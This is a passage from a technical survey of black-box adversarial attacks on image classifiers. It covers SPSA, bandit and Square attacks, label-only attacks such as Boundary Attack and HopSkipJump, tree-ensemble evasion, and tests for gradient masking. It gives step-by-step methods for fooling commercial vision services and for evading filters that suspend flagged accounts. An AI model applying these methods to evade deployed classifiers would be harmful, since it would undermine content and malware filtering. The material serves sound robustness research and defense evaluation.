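Uesato and colleagues examined five defenses, some of which Athalye's group was attacking with other methods at the same time. They used SPSA only where an ordinary gradient was unavailable or suspect. The middle column gives the accuracy they measured for each defense under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

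| Defense | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | 15% | 0% (SPSA) |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% (SPSA) |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 36% | 1% (gradients averaged over the randomness) |
| High-level guided denoiser, ImageNet | 75% | 0% (PGD) |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47% | 51% (SPSA) |

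SPSA works against both JPEG compression and PixelDefend's long loop because it treats the whole defense as one function. The 10% for PixelDefend is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA, although the two groups attacked different implementations. Uesato and colleagues described the probabilities of pixel values with a continuous function, so they could make images more probable with a gradient-based optimizer, which PixelDefend's designers had failed to do. Uesato and colleagues also caution that SPSA required a lot of computation against PixelDefend, so a longer search might find more adversarial examples.

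The guided denoiser won the 2017 NIPS contest, in which random resizing came second. This network cleans an image before classification and is trained to bring the classifier's logits closer to those for the unaltered image. Its designers tested it only with examples transferred from the undefended classifier. But the denoiser is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can run PGD on the denoiser and classifier together and does not need a gradient-free method.

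Adversarial training was the only defense that withstood SPSA. SPSA did slightly worse than PGD against it and found an adversarial example that PGD had missed on only 0.2% of images. If training had masked the network's gradients, SPSA should have succeeded on many images where PGD failed. Uesato and colleagues call this far from conclusive, and SPSA could also miss examples because its estimates are rough and its queries limited. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) later used the same comparison to test methods that give more weight to certain training images. These methods tended not to improve accuracy under SPSA, which suggests that they had masked gradients instead of adding robustness.

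### Google Cloud Vision

Commercial services often return less than a full list of scores. Google Cloud Vision, which labels photographs, returned up to ten labels per image, with confidence scores that did not add up to one. Google did not publish the full list of several thousand possible labels. Papernot's group had attacked a different service.

A targeted attack on such a service has no obvious starting point. If the attacker wants a picture of skiers labeled "dog" and "dog" is not in the list the service returns, small changes to the picture reveal nothing about the score for "dog". Ilyas and colleagues therefore started with a picture of a dog and gradually changed it to look like the picture of skiers.

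1. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog and clips each pixel value to within a wide margin of the corresponding value in the skiing picture.
2. The attacker estimates the gradient of the score for "dog" with NES and takes a step that raises it.
3. The attacker narrows the margin slightly. If "dog" would drop out of the returned labels, the attacker tries a smaller step or a smaller reduction.
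4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps until the margin equals the budget and "dog" is the top label.

When only the top label and its score were available, the attack succeeded against Inception v3 on 93.6% of images. It used a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as when all the scores were available.

They presented one example against Google's service, with a budget of 0.1, twice the one used on Inception v3. The final image looks like the skiers, but the service labeled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The list still included "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%, which fit the original scene. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimated that this image took about 20,000 queries. One image proves that a targeted attack was possible, but it doesn't give a success rate.

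Later untargeted attacks on the same service needed far fewer queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 substitute models to propose changes and queried the service to choose among them. With a perturbation budget of 12/255, it changed the top label of 91% of 100 images, using 2.9 queries on average. Changing the top label is far easier than producing a chosen one. Google's labels also overlap. The list for the skiing picture includes both "dog" and "dog-like mammal", and a switch from the first to the second would count as a success.

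### What an attacker knows about the gradient in advance

NES estimates the gradient from scratch at every step. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) proved in *Prior Convictions* that NES is nearly equivalent to least-squares estimation, which has the smallest error when the gradient could be any vector. Attacks therefore needed prior information about the gradient to use substantially fewer queries.

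They first tested how accurate a gradient estimate needs to be. They took a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.05, using the correct sign for a random 20% of the input coordinates and a random sign for the rest. This fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. Since about half of the random signs were also correct, about 60% of all the signs were correct, the same share as in the earlier example of a substitute model that agrees only modestly with its target.

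Two regularities in the gradients help the attacker. First, gradients change slowly during an attack. Successive gradients along the path that NES takes had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good first guess for the next. Second, neighboring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate one value for a whole block of pixels. For example, dividing an Inception v3 image into a 50 by 50 grid of blocks reduces the unknowns from 268,203 to 7,500. ZOO's coarse perturbations had already exploited this similarity between neighboring pixels.

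The resulting attack borrows from bandit optimization, in which a player learns only the payoff of the move just made. The attacker keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient. At each step, the attacker queries two points on either side of that guess and corrects it. Under a 2-norm budget, with $c$ and $\delta$ as small probe distances and $\eta$ and $s$ as step sizes, the updates are

$$\Delta = \frac{L\big(x+c(v+\delta u)\big)-L\big(x+c(v-\delta u)\big)}{c\,\delta}\,u,\qquad v\leftarrow v+\eta\Delta,\qquad x\leftarrow x+s\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}$$

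If moving the guess $v$ toward $u$ gives a higher loss than moving it away, the attacker shifts $v$ toward $u$. To work with blocks of pixels, the attacker stores $v$ at low resolution and enlarges it before querying. Each step takes only two queries because $v$ retains information from earlier queries.

The table compares untargeted attacks on Inception v3 under an infinity-norm budget, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

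| Attack | Average queries when successful | Failures | Average queries on images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Bandit attack, running guess only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Bandit attack, running guess and blocks | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |

In the first column, the running guess appears not to reduce the number of queries, because the attack also succeeds on harder images, which take more queries. On the images where NES succeeded, the full bandit attack needed about 40% as many queries as NES.

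### Square Attack

Some attacks don't estimate the gradient and instead keep any change that helps. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, picked a direction at random from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions and either added it to the image or subtracted it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, developed a more efficient search of this type. Their attacker now tries to lower the loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative loss means the model is wrong.

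Under an infinity-norm budget, the attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts every color channel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. It then makes one proposal per query. It chooses a square of side $h$ at a random position, draws one random sign $\rho_c$ for each color channel $c$, and sets

$$\delta_{ijc} = \begin{cases}2\epsilon\,\rho_c & \text{if pixel } (i,j) \text{ is in the square}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \hat x_{\text{new}} = \Pi(\hat x+\delta)$$

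where $\Pi$ is the clipping step from PGD. A value that already sits at $+\epsilon$ stays there if the sign is positive and moves to $-\epsilon$ if it is negative, so apart from the limits of the color range every value always uses the whole budget. The attack keeps the proposal only if the loss falls:

$$\hat x \leftarrow \hat x_{\text{new}}\quad\text{if}\quad L(\hat x_{\text{new}})<L(\hat x)$$

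Otherwise it discards the proposal and tries another square. It stops at the first misclassification.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On ImageNet, they start at 5% of the image area. With a limit of 10,000 queries, their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. For Inception v3, the side length falls from 67 pixels to 4.

Changing square regions of pixels works well against convolutional networks because their first layer processes small square patches. Suppose the patches are 3 by 3 pixels and the attacker may change 36 pixels. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete patches, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 by 18 strip contains none. Experiments on the ResNet-50 classifier support this. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, changing squares with independent signs took 153, and changing squares with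 one sign per channel took 73.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on three undefended ImageNet classifiers at a perturbation budget of 0.05. They first fixed an error in the bandit attack's code, which lowered its average on Inception v3 from 1,117 to 957 queries. SignHunter, also compared, searches for the sign of each component of the gradient. Each cell gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, followed by the failure rate.

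| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit attack | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

On VGG-16 the median attack took a single query, so for at least half of the images the random stripes were enough. The low counts partly reflect how easy the targets were, since these networks had no defense and the budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) was large.

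### Score-based attacks on masked gradients

An attack that avoids backpropagation can still fail against a model with masked gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on the handwritten-digit network that Mądry's group had adversarially trained for the infinity norm. Gradient masking makes PGD ineffective against this network under a 2-norm budget. The table shows the network's accuracy under several attacks, with each black-box attack limited to 10,000 queries.

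| Attack | 2-norm budget 2.0 | 2-norm budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 79.6% | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% |
| Bandit attack | 80.1% | 32.4% |
| Guo and colleagues' attack | 87.6% | 75.8% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% |

At a budget of 2.0, the bandit attack did no better than a single run of PGD. It estimates a slope over a short distance, so a flat region can mislead it just as it misleads backpropagation. The 2-norm version of Square Attack instead makes large moves by erasing the perturbation in one square window and using the freed budget in another. SignHunter failed because it tries only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount, which is a poor use of a 2-norm budget.

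Square Attack also did well against clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defenses that limit the size of the logits or the differences between them. Against clean logit pairing on handwritten digits, one run of PGD left 62.4% accuracy, PGD with 10,000 restarts left 4.1%, and a single run of Square Attack with at most 20,000 queries left 6.1%. Against logit squeezing on CIFAR-10, PGD with 100 restarts was stronger, leaving 1.7% accuracy compared with 7.2% for Square Attack.

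Adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy. At an infinity-norm budget of 0.3, the digit network from Mądry's group kept 88.25% accuracy under Square Attack, close to the 88.13% under the best white-box attack. The Square Attack result took 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million per image. A network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, kept 92.58% under Square Attack, slightly below the 93.33% under the previous best attack. Because two very different searches left nearly the same accuracy, that accuracy is more likely to come from robustness than from masking.

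Score-based attacks need scores that vary. If a model returned only +1 or −1, as in the earlier linear example, Square Attack would reject every proposal that didn't change the label, and NES would estimate a slope of zero unless some of its random points crossed the boundary. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a variant of Square Attack converges, but their proof assumes a smooth loss and no perturbation budget.

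Square Attack is now part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defenses. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defense that alters the returned scores, still describes Square Attack as highly query-efficient but does not rank it against newer attacks. Some newer attacks solve a different problem. BruSLeAttack (2024), for example, limits how many pixels change instead of how much each one changes. Square Attack therefore remains a common reference point in 2026, but this does not show that it is the best attack available.

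## 2017–2022: attacks that use only the predicted label

The predicted label gives an attacker useful information only near the decision boundary. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and move it toward the original while keeping the label wrong.

Finding a point on the decision boundary takes few queries. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between the original image and a misclassified one, and each query at a midpoint halves the interval that contains the change. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length. Finding a place where the boundary passes close to the original is harder, since a line in a random direction usually leads to a very visible change.

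### Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, used a random walk along the decision boundary to find adversarial examples from predicted labels alone. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted attack starts from any image of the target class.

1. The attacker draws a random perturbation and scales its length to a fraction $\delta$ of the current distance to the original.
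2. The attacker adds it and projects the result onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current image. This makes the move purely sideways.
3. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves a fraction $\epsilon$ of the distance toward the original and queries again. (This $\epsilon$ is a step size, not a perturbation budget.)
4. The attacker keeps the new image if the model still misclassifies it, and otherwise goes back to the old one.

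The attack adjusts both the sideways step size $\delta$ and the step size toward the original $\epsilon$ as it runs. Over a short enough distance the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of sideways moves stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary curves within one step, and the attack reduces $\delta$. It reduces $\epsilon$ when too many moves toward the original fail. At a point where the boundary is locally closest to the original, every such move fails, so $\epsilon$ shrinks toward zero and the attack stops.

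On the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, Boundary Attack's median squared change per value was $1.0\times10^{-7}$, compared with $0.75\times10^{-7}$ for DeepFool and $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which are both white-box. These correspond to typical changes of less than a fifth of one step on the 8-bit scale, so saving the image as an ordinary file would erase most of them. But Boundary Attack made about 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. At 1,800 requests a minute, the limit Google set for its image service at the time, 1.2 million queries take about 11 hours. Boundary Attack needed far fewer queries to reach changes that were larger but still too small to see.

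Defensive distillation made little difference to the attack, as expected, because the attack does not use the softmax. When converted to 2-norms, the changes to the images were about 8% larger with distillation than without it on handwritten digits, and 50% larger on CIFAR-10.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognize over 500 brands and over 10,000 celebrities respectively. They used only the top name in each response and counted the attack as a success if that name changed or disappeared. A few images, including ones of the Shell and SAP logos, needed changes as small as those needed on ImageNet models. Most needed a mean squared change between 0.001 and 0.01, which is a typical change of 8 to 25 out of 255 in each pixel value. Brendel and colleagues describe most of the results as close to indistinguishable from the originals, which seems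 generous for the largest changes. They showed five examples per model and gave no success rate.

### Searching over directions

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turned the problem into one that standard gradient-free methods can handle. Instead of searching for an image, they search for a direction $\theta$ from the original $x_0$ in which the boundary is close. For a model $f$ and correct label $y_0$, they minimize

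$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda>0 : f\Big(x_0+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big)\ne y_0\Big\}$$

The distance $g$ to the boundary usually changes gradually as the direction turns, even though the label jumps from one class to another. Suppose an input has two values, the original is at $(0,0)$, and the model misclassifies every point where $x_1+2x_2>2$. The boundary is 2.00 away along the first axis. Turning the direction by 10 degrees toward the second axis shortens this to 1.50, and the shortest distance is 0.89, at about 63 degrees.

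The attacker measures $g$ by binary search, then estimates its slope from random changes $u$ to the direction:

$$\hat g = \frac{g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u$$

This is a one-sided version of the estimator used in NES, with the distance in place of the loss. Cheng and colleagues averaged 20 such estimates per step, and each estimate required its own binary search, so every step took many queries. They proved that the method converges if $g$ is smooth, whereas Boundary Attack had no such guarantee.

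On handwritten digits, their attack reached an average perturbation 2-norm of 1.05 with about 52,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was at 1.11 after 143,000. But in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack ended slightly closer to the original image with a similar number of queries.

### HopSkipJump

Boundary Attack discards every failed proposal, even though a failure also shows on which side of the boundary a point lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both outcomes to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Let $\phi(x')$ be $+1$ if the model misclassifies $x'$ and $-1$ if not. At a point $x_t$ on the boundary, the attacker queries $B$ points in random directions $u_b$ of length 1 and computes

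$$\widetilde{\nabla S}(x_t,\delta) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Here $S$ is the wrong class's score minus the correct class's, which the attacker never sees, and $\delta$ is a small probe distance. The attack averages the probe directions after reversing those that lead to correctly classified points. Every term then points toward the misclassified side, while the sideways components vary at random and tend to cancel.

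In the two-dimensional example, suppose binary search has brought the attacker to $(2,0)$. With $\delta=0.1$, four probes might give these results.

| Direction $u$ | Point queried | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80) | (2.060, 0.080) | misclassified | (0.60, 0.80) |
| (−0.80, 0.60) | (1.920, 0.060) | misclassified | (−0.80, 0.60) |
| (0.28, −0.96) | (2.028, −0.096) | correct | (−0.28, 0.96) |
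| (0.96, 0.28) | (2.096, 0.028) | misclassified | (0.96, 0.28) |

The average is $(0.12, 0.66)$, about 16 degrees away from the true normal. The attacker steps in that direction, deeper into the misclassified region. In round $t$, the attacker first tries a step length equal to the current distance to the original divided by $\sqrt t$, and halves it until the label is wrong. In the first round this length is 2, which leads to $(2.36, 1.97)$. A binary search back toward the original then ends at $(0.75, 0.63)$. This one round cuts the distance to the original from 2 to 0.98, close to the minimum of 0.89.

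Each estimate is much rougher when the input has thousands of values. For a CIFAR-10 image and a flat boundary, 100 probes give an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.14 to the true normal. NES with 100 random directions gives an estimate with a similarity of about 0.18 to the gradient, but it uses two queries per direction, so a label at the boundary is almost as useful as a score.

This works only when the attacker's current image is very close to the boundary. A random probe of length $\delta$ on a CIFAR-10 image moves only about $\delta/55$ toward or away from the boundary, because nearly all of its length runs parallel to it. If the image is farther away than that, almost every probe returns the same label. The attack therefore runs about 18 steps of binary search per round on CIFAR-10. It also subtracts the average of the $\phi$ values from each one, which reduces the noise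 when one label is still more common than the other.

The table gives the median 2-norm distance each attack reached after a given number of queries, as measured by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. Both networks are ResNets.

| Task | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | Cheng and colleagues | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
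| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | Cheng and colleagues | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | Cheng and colleagues | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

The two groups' figures for Boundary Attack are hard to reconcile. Cheng's group reported an average of 5.98 on a ResNet-50 after 123,000 queries, more than twice the median here after 20,000. A few difficult images raise an average more than a median, and the setups may have differed in other ways.

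Attacks still need many more queries without the model's scores. The infinity-norm version of HopSkipJump had a median distance of 0.057 on ImageNet after 1,000 queries, while Square Attack, which uses scores, needed an average of 73 queries to succeed at a budget of 0.05 against a network of the same design.

The attack distinguished masked gradients from robustness fairly well on defended digit classifiers. At an infinity-norm budget of 0.3, it succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries against a distilled network, and on 99% with 50,000. It succeeded on 82% with 2,000 queries against region-based classification, which takes a majority vote over random points around the input, although the random votes sometimes caused errors in the binary search and slowed the attack. Against the network that Mądry's group had adversarially trained, it succeeded on only 11% with 50,000 queries. The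 network's accuracy was still 87.58%, within a percentage point of its accuracy under Square Attack and the best white-box attack.

Recent label-only attacks often search over directions, as Cheng's group did. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) searches a discrete set of directions for the closest boundary, with the same objective as the earlier RayS attack. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) adds information from substitute models, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) aims to reduce queries. *GuidedRay* (2026) applies the approach to targeted attacks.

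### Tree ensembles

Tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, have no useful gradient anywhere. Each decision tree compares input values with fixed thresholds until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all the trees. The total is a step function of the input, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. A label-only attack doesn't need a substitute model, which is an advantage here because substitutes had copied even a single decision tree poorly.

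Cheng and colleagues attacked a gradient-boosted digit classifier that had 98.09% accuracy. The average 2-norm change was 0.61 after about 5,000 queries and 0.55 after 32,000. This classifier has no gradient, but it was easier to fool than their convolutional network for the same digits. On that network, the attack needed changes of 1.01 after 126,000 queries, and Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed 0.99.

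HopSkipJump also worked on a random forest that first turned every pixel black or white. With the cutoff at 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial examples were within a 2-norm distance of 3 from the original images after 1,000 queries. With the cutoff at 0.5, HopSkipJump needed 25,000 queries to reach 99%, and Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5. A change with a 2-norm of 3 can raise all 784 pixels of a black image past 0.1 but only 36 past 0.5, so the second model was harder to fool for a reason unrelated to gradients.

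An attacker who has the trees can do better than search. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, compute the smallest change that flips the label, using a solver for mixed-integer linear programs. These are optimization problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable $p_i$ is 1 if the input is below threshold $i$ and 0 otherwise, and a variable $l_j$ is 1 for the leaf that the input reaches. The constraints require that

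- the answers about each feature agree with each other (a value below 1 is also below 2),
- each tree has exactly one active leaf, which matches those answers, and
- the total of the active leaves has the opposite sign from the original's.

One of their examples is a single tree that first checks whether feature $x_0$ is below 2. If it is, the score is −2 when $x_0$ is also below 1, and +1 otherwise. If $x_0$ is 2 or more, the score depends on a second feature, $x_1$, and is +2 at $x_1=3$. The input $(0,3)$ scores −2. With $p_0$ for "$x_0$ is below 2", $p_1$ for "$x_0$ is below 1" and $p_2$ for "$x_1$ is below 1", the squared distance to the nearest input with given answers is

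$$4-3p_0-p_1+4p_2$$

The original has $p_0=p_1=1$ and $p_2=0$, so its score is 0. Raising $x_0$ to 1 changes $p_1$ to 0 and the score to +1, with a penalty of 1. Raising it to 2 would have a penalty of 4, so the solver sets $x_0$ to 1. Because the output is constant between thresholds, comparing the values at these edges is enough to find the true minimum.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input gives an ensemble a positive total is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every ensemble. In practice, the solver handled ordinary trained models. They compared seven models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, including logistic regressions, a neural network and a support vector machine. The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to fool under all four measures of distance, although their error rates on clean images were 0.25% and 0.20%. The distances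 for the neural network and the support vector machine come from approximate searches, so the true distances may be shorter.

They then hardened the boosted trees by adding adversarial examples with up to 28 changed pixels to each round of training. This made the exact search much harder, and after a day on a six-core processor the solver had not found the smallest change for the new model. The best changes it found within an hour altered more pixels than were needed to fool any other model in the comparison. But the hardened model was less robust when measured by the largest change to any pixel, the 2-norm or the sum of the changes, since adversarial examples were now closer to the original images than before.

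Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, gave up the guarantee of an optimal answer to gain speed. Their attack searches directly over combinations of leaves, one per tree, for a combination that gives the wrong label and lies close to the original input. This search can be thousands of times faster than the solver. It also found smaller changes than label-only attacks did, so label-only results can make a tree ensemble look more robust than it is.

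### Hidden preprocessing

Most tests of label-only attacks send images straight to a classifier, but a real service usually crops, resizes, rounds or compresses them first. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that just one of these steps makes leading attacks up to seven times less effective. Preprocessing discards some changes to the image, and an attacker who does not know which ones will waste queries on them.

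If a service shrinks a 1,000 × 1,000 photograph to 224 × 224 by keeping some pixels and discarding the rest, only 5% of the pixels reach the classifier. An attacker who spreads the change over the whole photograph then needs a 2-norm about 4.5 times as large as one who changes only those pixels. Rounding to 8-bit values is a particular problem for HopSkipJump. When the current image is at a distance of 1 from a CIFAR-10 original, each probe changes a typical value by well under a tenth of an 8-bit step, so rounding removes the change. Preprocessing may also explain some of the large changes that Clarifai's models required, though Brendel's group did not test this.

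The protection fails once the attacker knows the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues inferred it in a few hundred queries, using images at the decision boundary, where almost any change that reaches the classifier can flip the label. If an attacker repeatedly alters only the border of such an image and the label never changes, the service probably crops the border.

For cropping and resizing, Sitawarin and colleagues bypass the preprocessor by running the attack on images of the size the classifier receives, then building a full-size image that the preprocessor turns into the adversarial image the attack found. For rounding and JPEG compression, they adapt the gradient estimate to the preprocessor. These attacks were as effective on the whole system as ordinary attacks are on the classifier alone, so the preprocessing had only made adversarial examples harder to find, not removed them.

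Resizing can even help an attacker. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao et al. (2022) designed a label-only attack that exploits the scaling step and the classifier together. They found that most existing defenses for the scaling step did not stop it, and that exploiting this step also made standard black-box attacks considerably stronger. They demonstrated the problem on a commercial image-analysis service.

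The number of queries may understate how hard it is to attack such services. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a filter for malware or harmful images may suspend an account after too many flagged submissions. Attacks that follow the decision boundary trigger many flags. About half of HopSkipJump's probes, for example, land on the flagged side by design. Their modified attacks cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but often needed many more queries in total. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright had suggested hindering boundary attacks by adding an "unknown" class for low-confidence inputs, which would widen the boundary these attacks depend on. Other services look for series of nearly identical queries.

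## 2018–2026: telling masked gradients from robustness

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack missed adversarial examples. To find out which, Athalye and colleagues studied each ICLR defense and built an attack for it, which takes time and expertise. They also described five results that suggest masked gradients. Readers can often spot these results in a defense's own evaluation.

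### Five warning signs

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. With access to the weights, an iterative attack is strictly stronger, so if FGSM beats PGD, then PGD has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. An attacker with the weights can also do everything that an attacker without them can, and should never do worse.
3. Attacks with an unlimited budget do not reach 100% success. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so no classifier should keep any accuracy.
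4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Trying 100,000 random points is a very inefficient search, and a useful gradient should beat it.
5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate. Every image within a small budget is also within a larger one, so the attacker only gains options.

Some of the defenses described earlier showed these signs. Transferred examples fooled models with thermometer encoding more often than the designers' white-box attack did, and an unlimited attack on Defense-GAN fooled its weakest model on only 30% of digits.

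### Ballot classifiers

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found the third and fifth signs in undefended networks. They trained six kinds of classifier to distinguish filled bubbles on a scanned ballot from empty ones. They assumed an attacker who has compromised the ballot printing and wants to print bubbles that look empty to a voter but that the machine counts as votes.

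They attacked each classifier with APGD, a version of PGD that needs no tuning. They ran it once with cross-entropy, the usual loss, and once with the difference between the two logits. The table gives the accuracy of one network design, ResNet-20, trained on clear bubbles either alone or with artificial ambiguous marks added. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can set every pixel to any value.

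| Training images | Loss used in the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear and ambiguous | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the attack uses cross-entropy loss, the first network appears to withstand it even if the attacker can replace the image with any other, and the second becomes more accurate as the perturbation budget grows. Neither result is possible if the attack works.

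The cause is the same numerical problem as in defensive distillation. For one image, the network's logits were 49.218 for the correct class and −48.582 for the other, which gives the wrong class a probability of about $3\times10^{-43}$. The smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision is about $10^{-38}$, and the computation returned zero. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities minus the correct label written as a vector:

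$$(1,\,0)-(1,\,0)=(0,\,0)$$

Backpropagation multiplies this zero gradient by the derivatives of all the earlier layers, so the gradient at the input is also zero. A similar image had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, which gave the wrong class a probability of about $10^{-16}$. The gradient was therefore tiny but not zero, and PGD could still use it because PGD uses only the gradient's sign.

In distillation, the high training temperature had enlarged the logits. Here ordinary training enlarged them, probably because the task is so easy. When Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD on the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles they tried. They believe they are the first to report gradient masking in a classifier without a defense.

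The two networks in the table show similar warning signs but differ greatly in robustness. Under the better attack, the network trained on clear bubbles kept 99.5% accuracy at 16/255, while the other fell to 0% at 4/255. A researcher can use the signs to tell that an attack has failed, but needs a working attack to learn how robust the model is.

### A defense that passes all five tests

A defense can also appear robust because of masked gradients and still show none of the five signs. All five signs depend on comparing the results of attacks. If a defense weakens the attacks without changing their ranking by success rate, the comparisons look normal.

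Parametric noise injection, the learned noise described earlier, does this. Its designers reported none of the five signs. In tests by Popovic and colleagues, PGD beat FGSM on every noisy network, as it should. But when PGD averaged its gradients over the noise, the noisy network was less accurate than the same network without noise in all 16 combinations of network, noise and budget tested.

Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that used the five signs as a checklist and took the absence of these signs as evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues had not claimed this, and wrote that the signs may not cover every case of masked gradients. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks with averaged gradients to the tests, but warn that these may also miss some cases.

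### Comparing the gradient with measured slopes

Another test checks the gradient directly against the loss. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) ran it on their defense, which passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, and then through an ordinary classifier. They trained the filters so that the gradients through them point in different directions, so an attacker who averages the gradients gets a weak signal.

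For each image they drew ten random directions $v$ of length 1 and computed the mismatch

$$\Delta_v = \left|\,v\cdot\nabla_x L(x) - \frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}\,\right|$$

for steps $\eta$ of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The fraction is the slope of the loss measured by finite differences, as in ZOO, and the first term is the slope that the gradient predicts. The median gradient had a length of 1.67, and the median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008. Guesmi and Shafique concluded that the gradients were informative and not masked.

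The mismatch looks small next to 1.67, but a random direction in a space with so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The classifier was a vision transformer, which usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, or 150,528 values. Along a random direction, a gradient of length 1.67 predicts a slope of only about

$$\frac{1.67}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.004$$

The mismatch is at least as large as the slope being checked. The result would have looked about the same if the software had returned a gradient of zero for every image. Directions close to the gradient would make a better test, because the predicted slope along them is hundreds of times larger.

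The test also covers a very short distance. Even at the largest step, a typical input value changes by about 0.00003, while attacks on this defense can change each value by up to 4/255, some 600 times as much. A gradient that is exact over the test's distance can still be useless over the distance an attack covers.

Finally, Guesmi and Shafique computed the gradient with the identity function in place of the filters, although the filters are differentiable. The identity function seems to be a poor substitute. With a ResNet classifier behind the filters, accuracy under PGD was 60.19% when the attack used the identity function and 53.78% when it used the filters' real derivatives.

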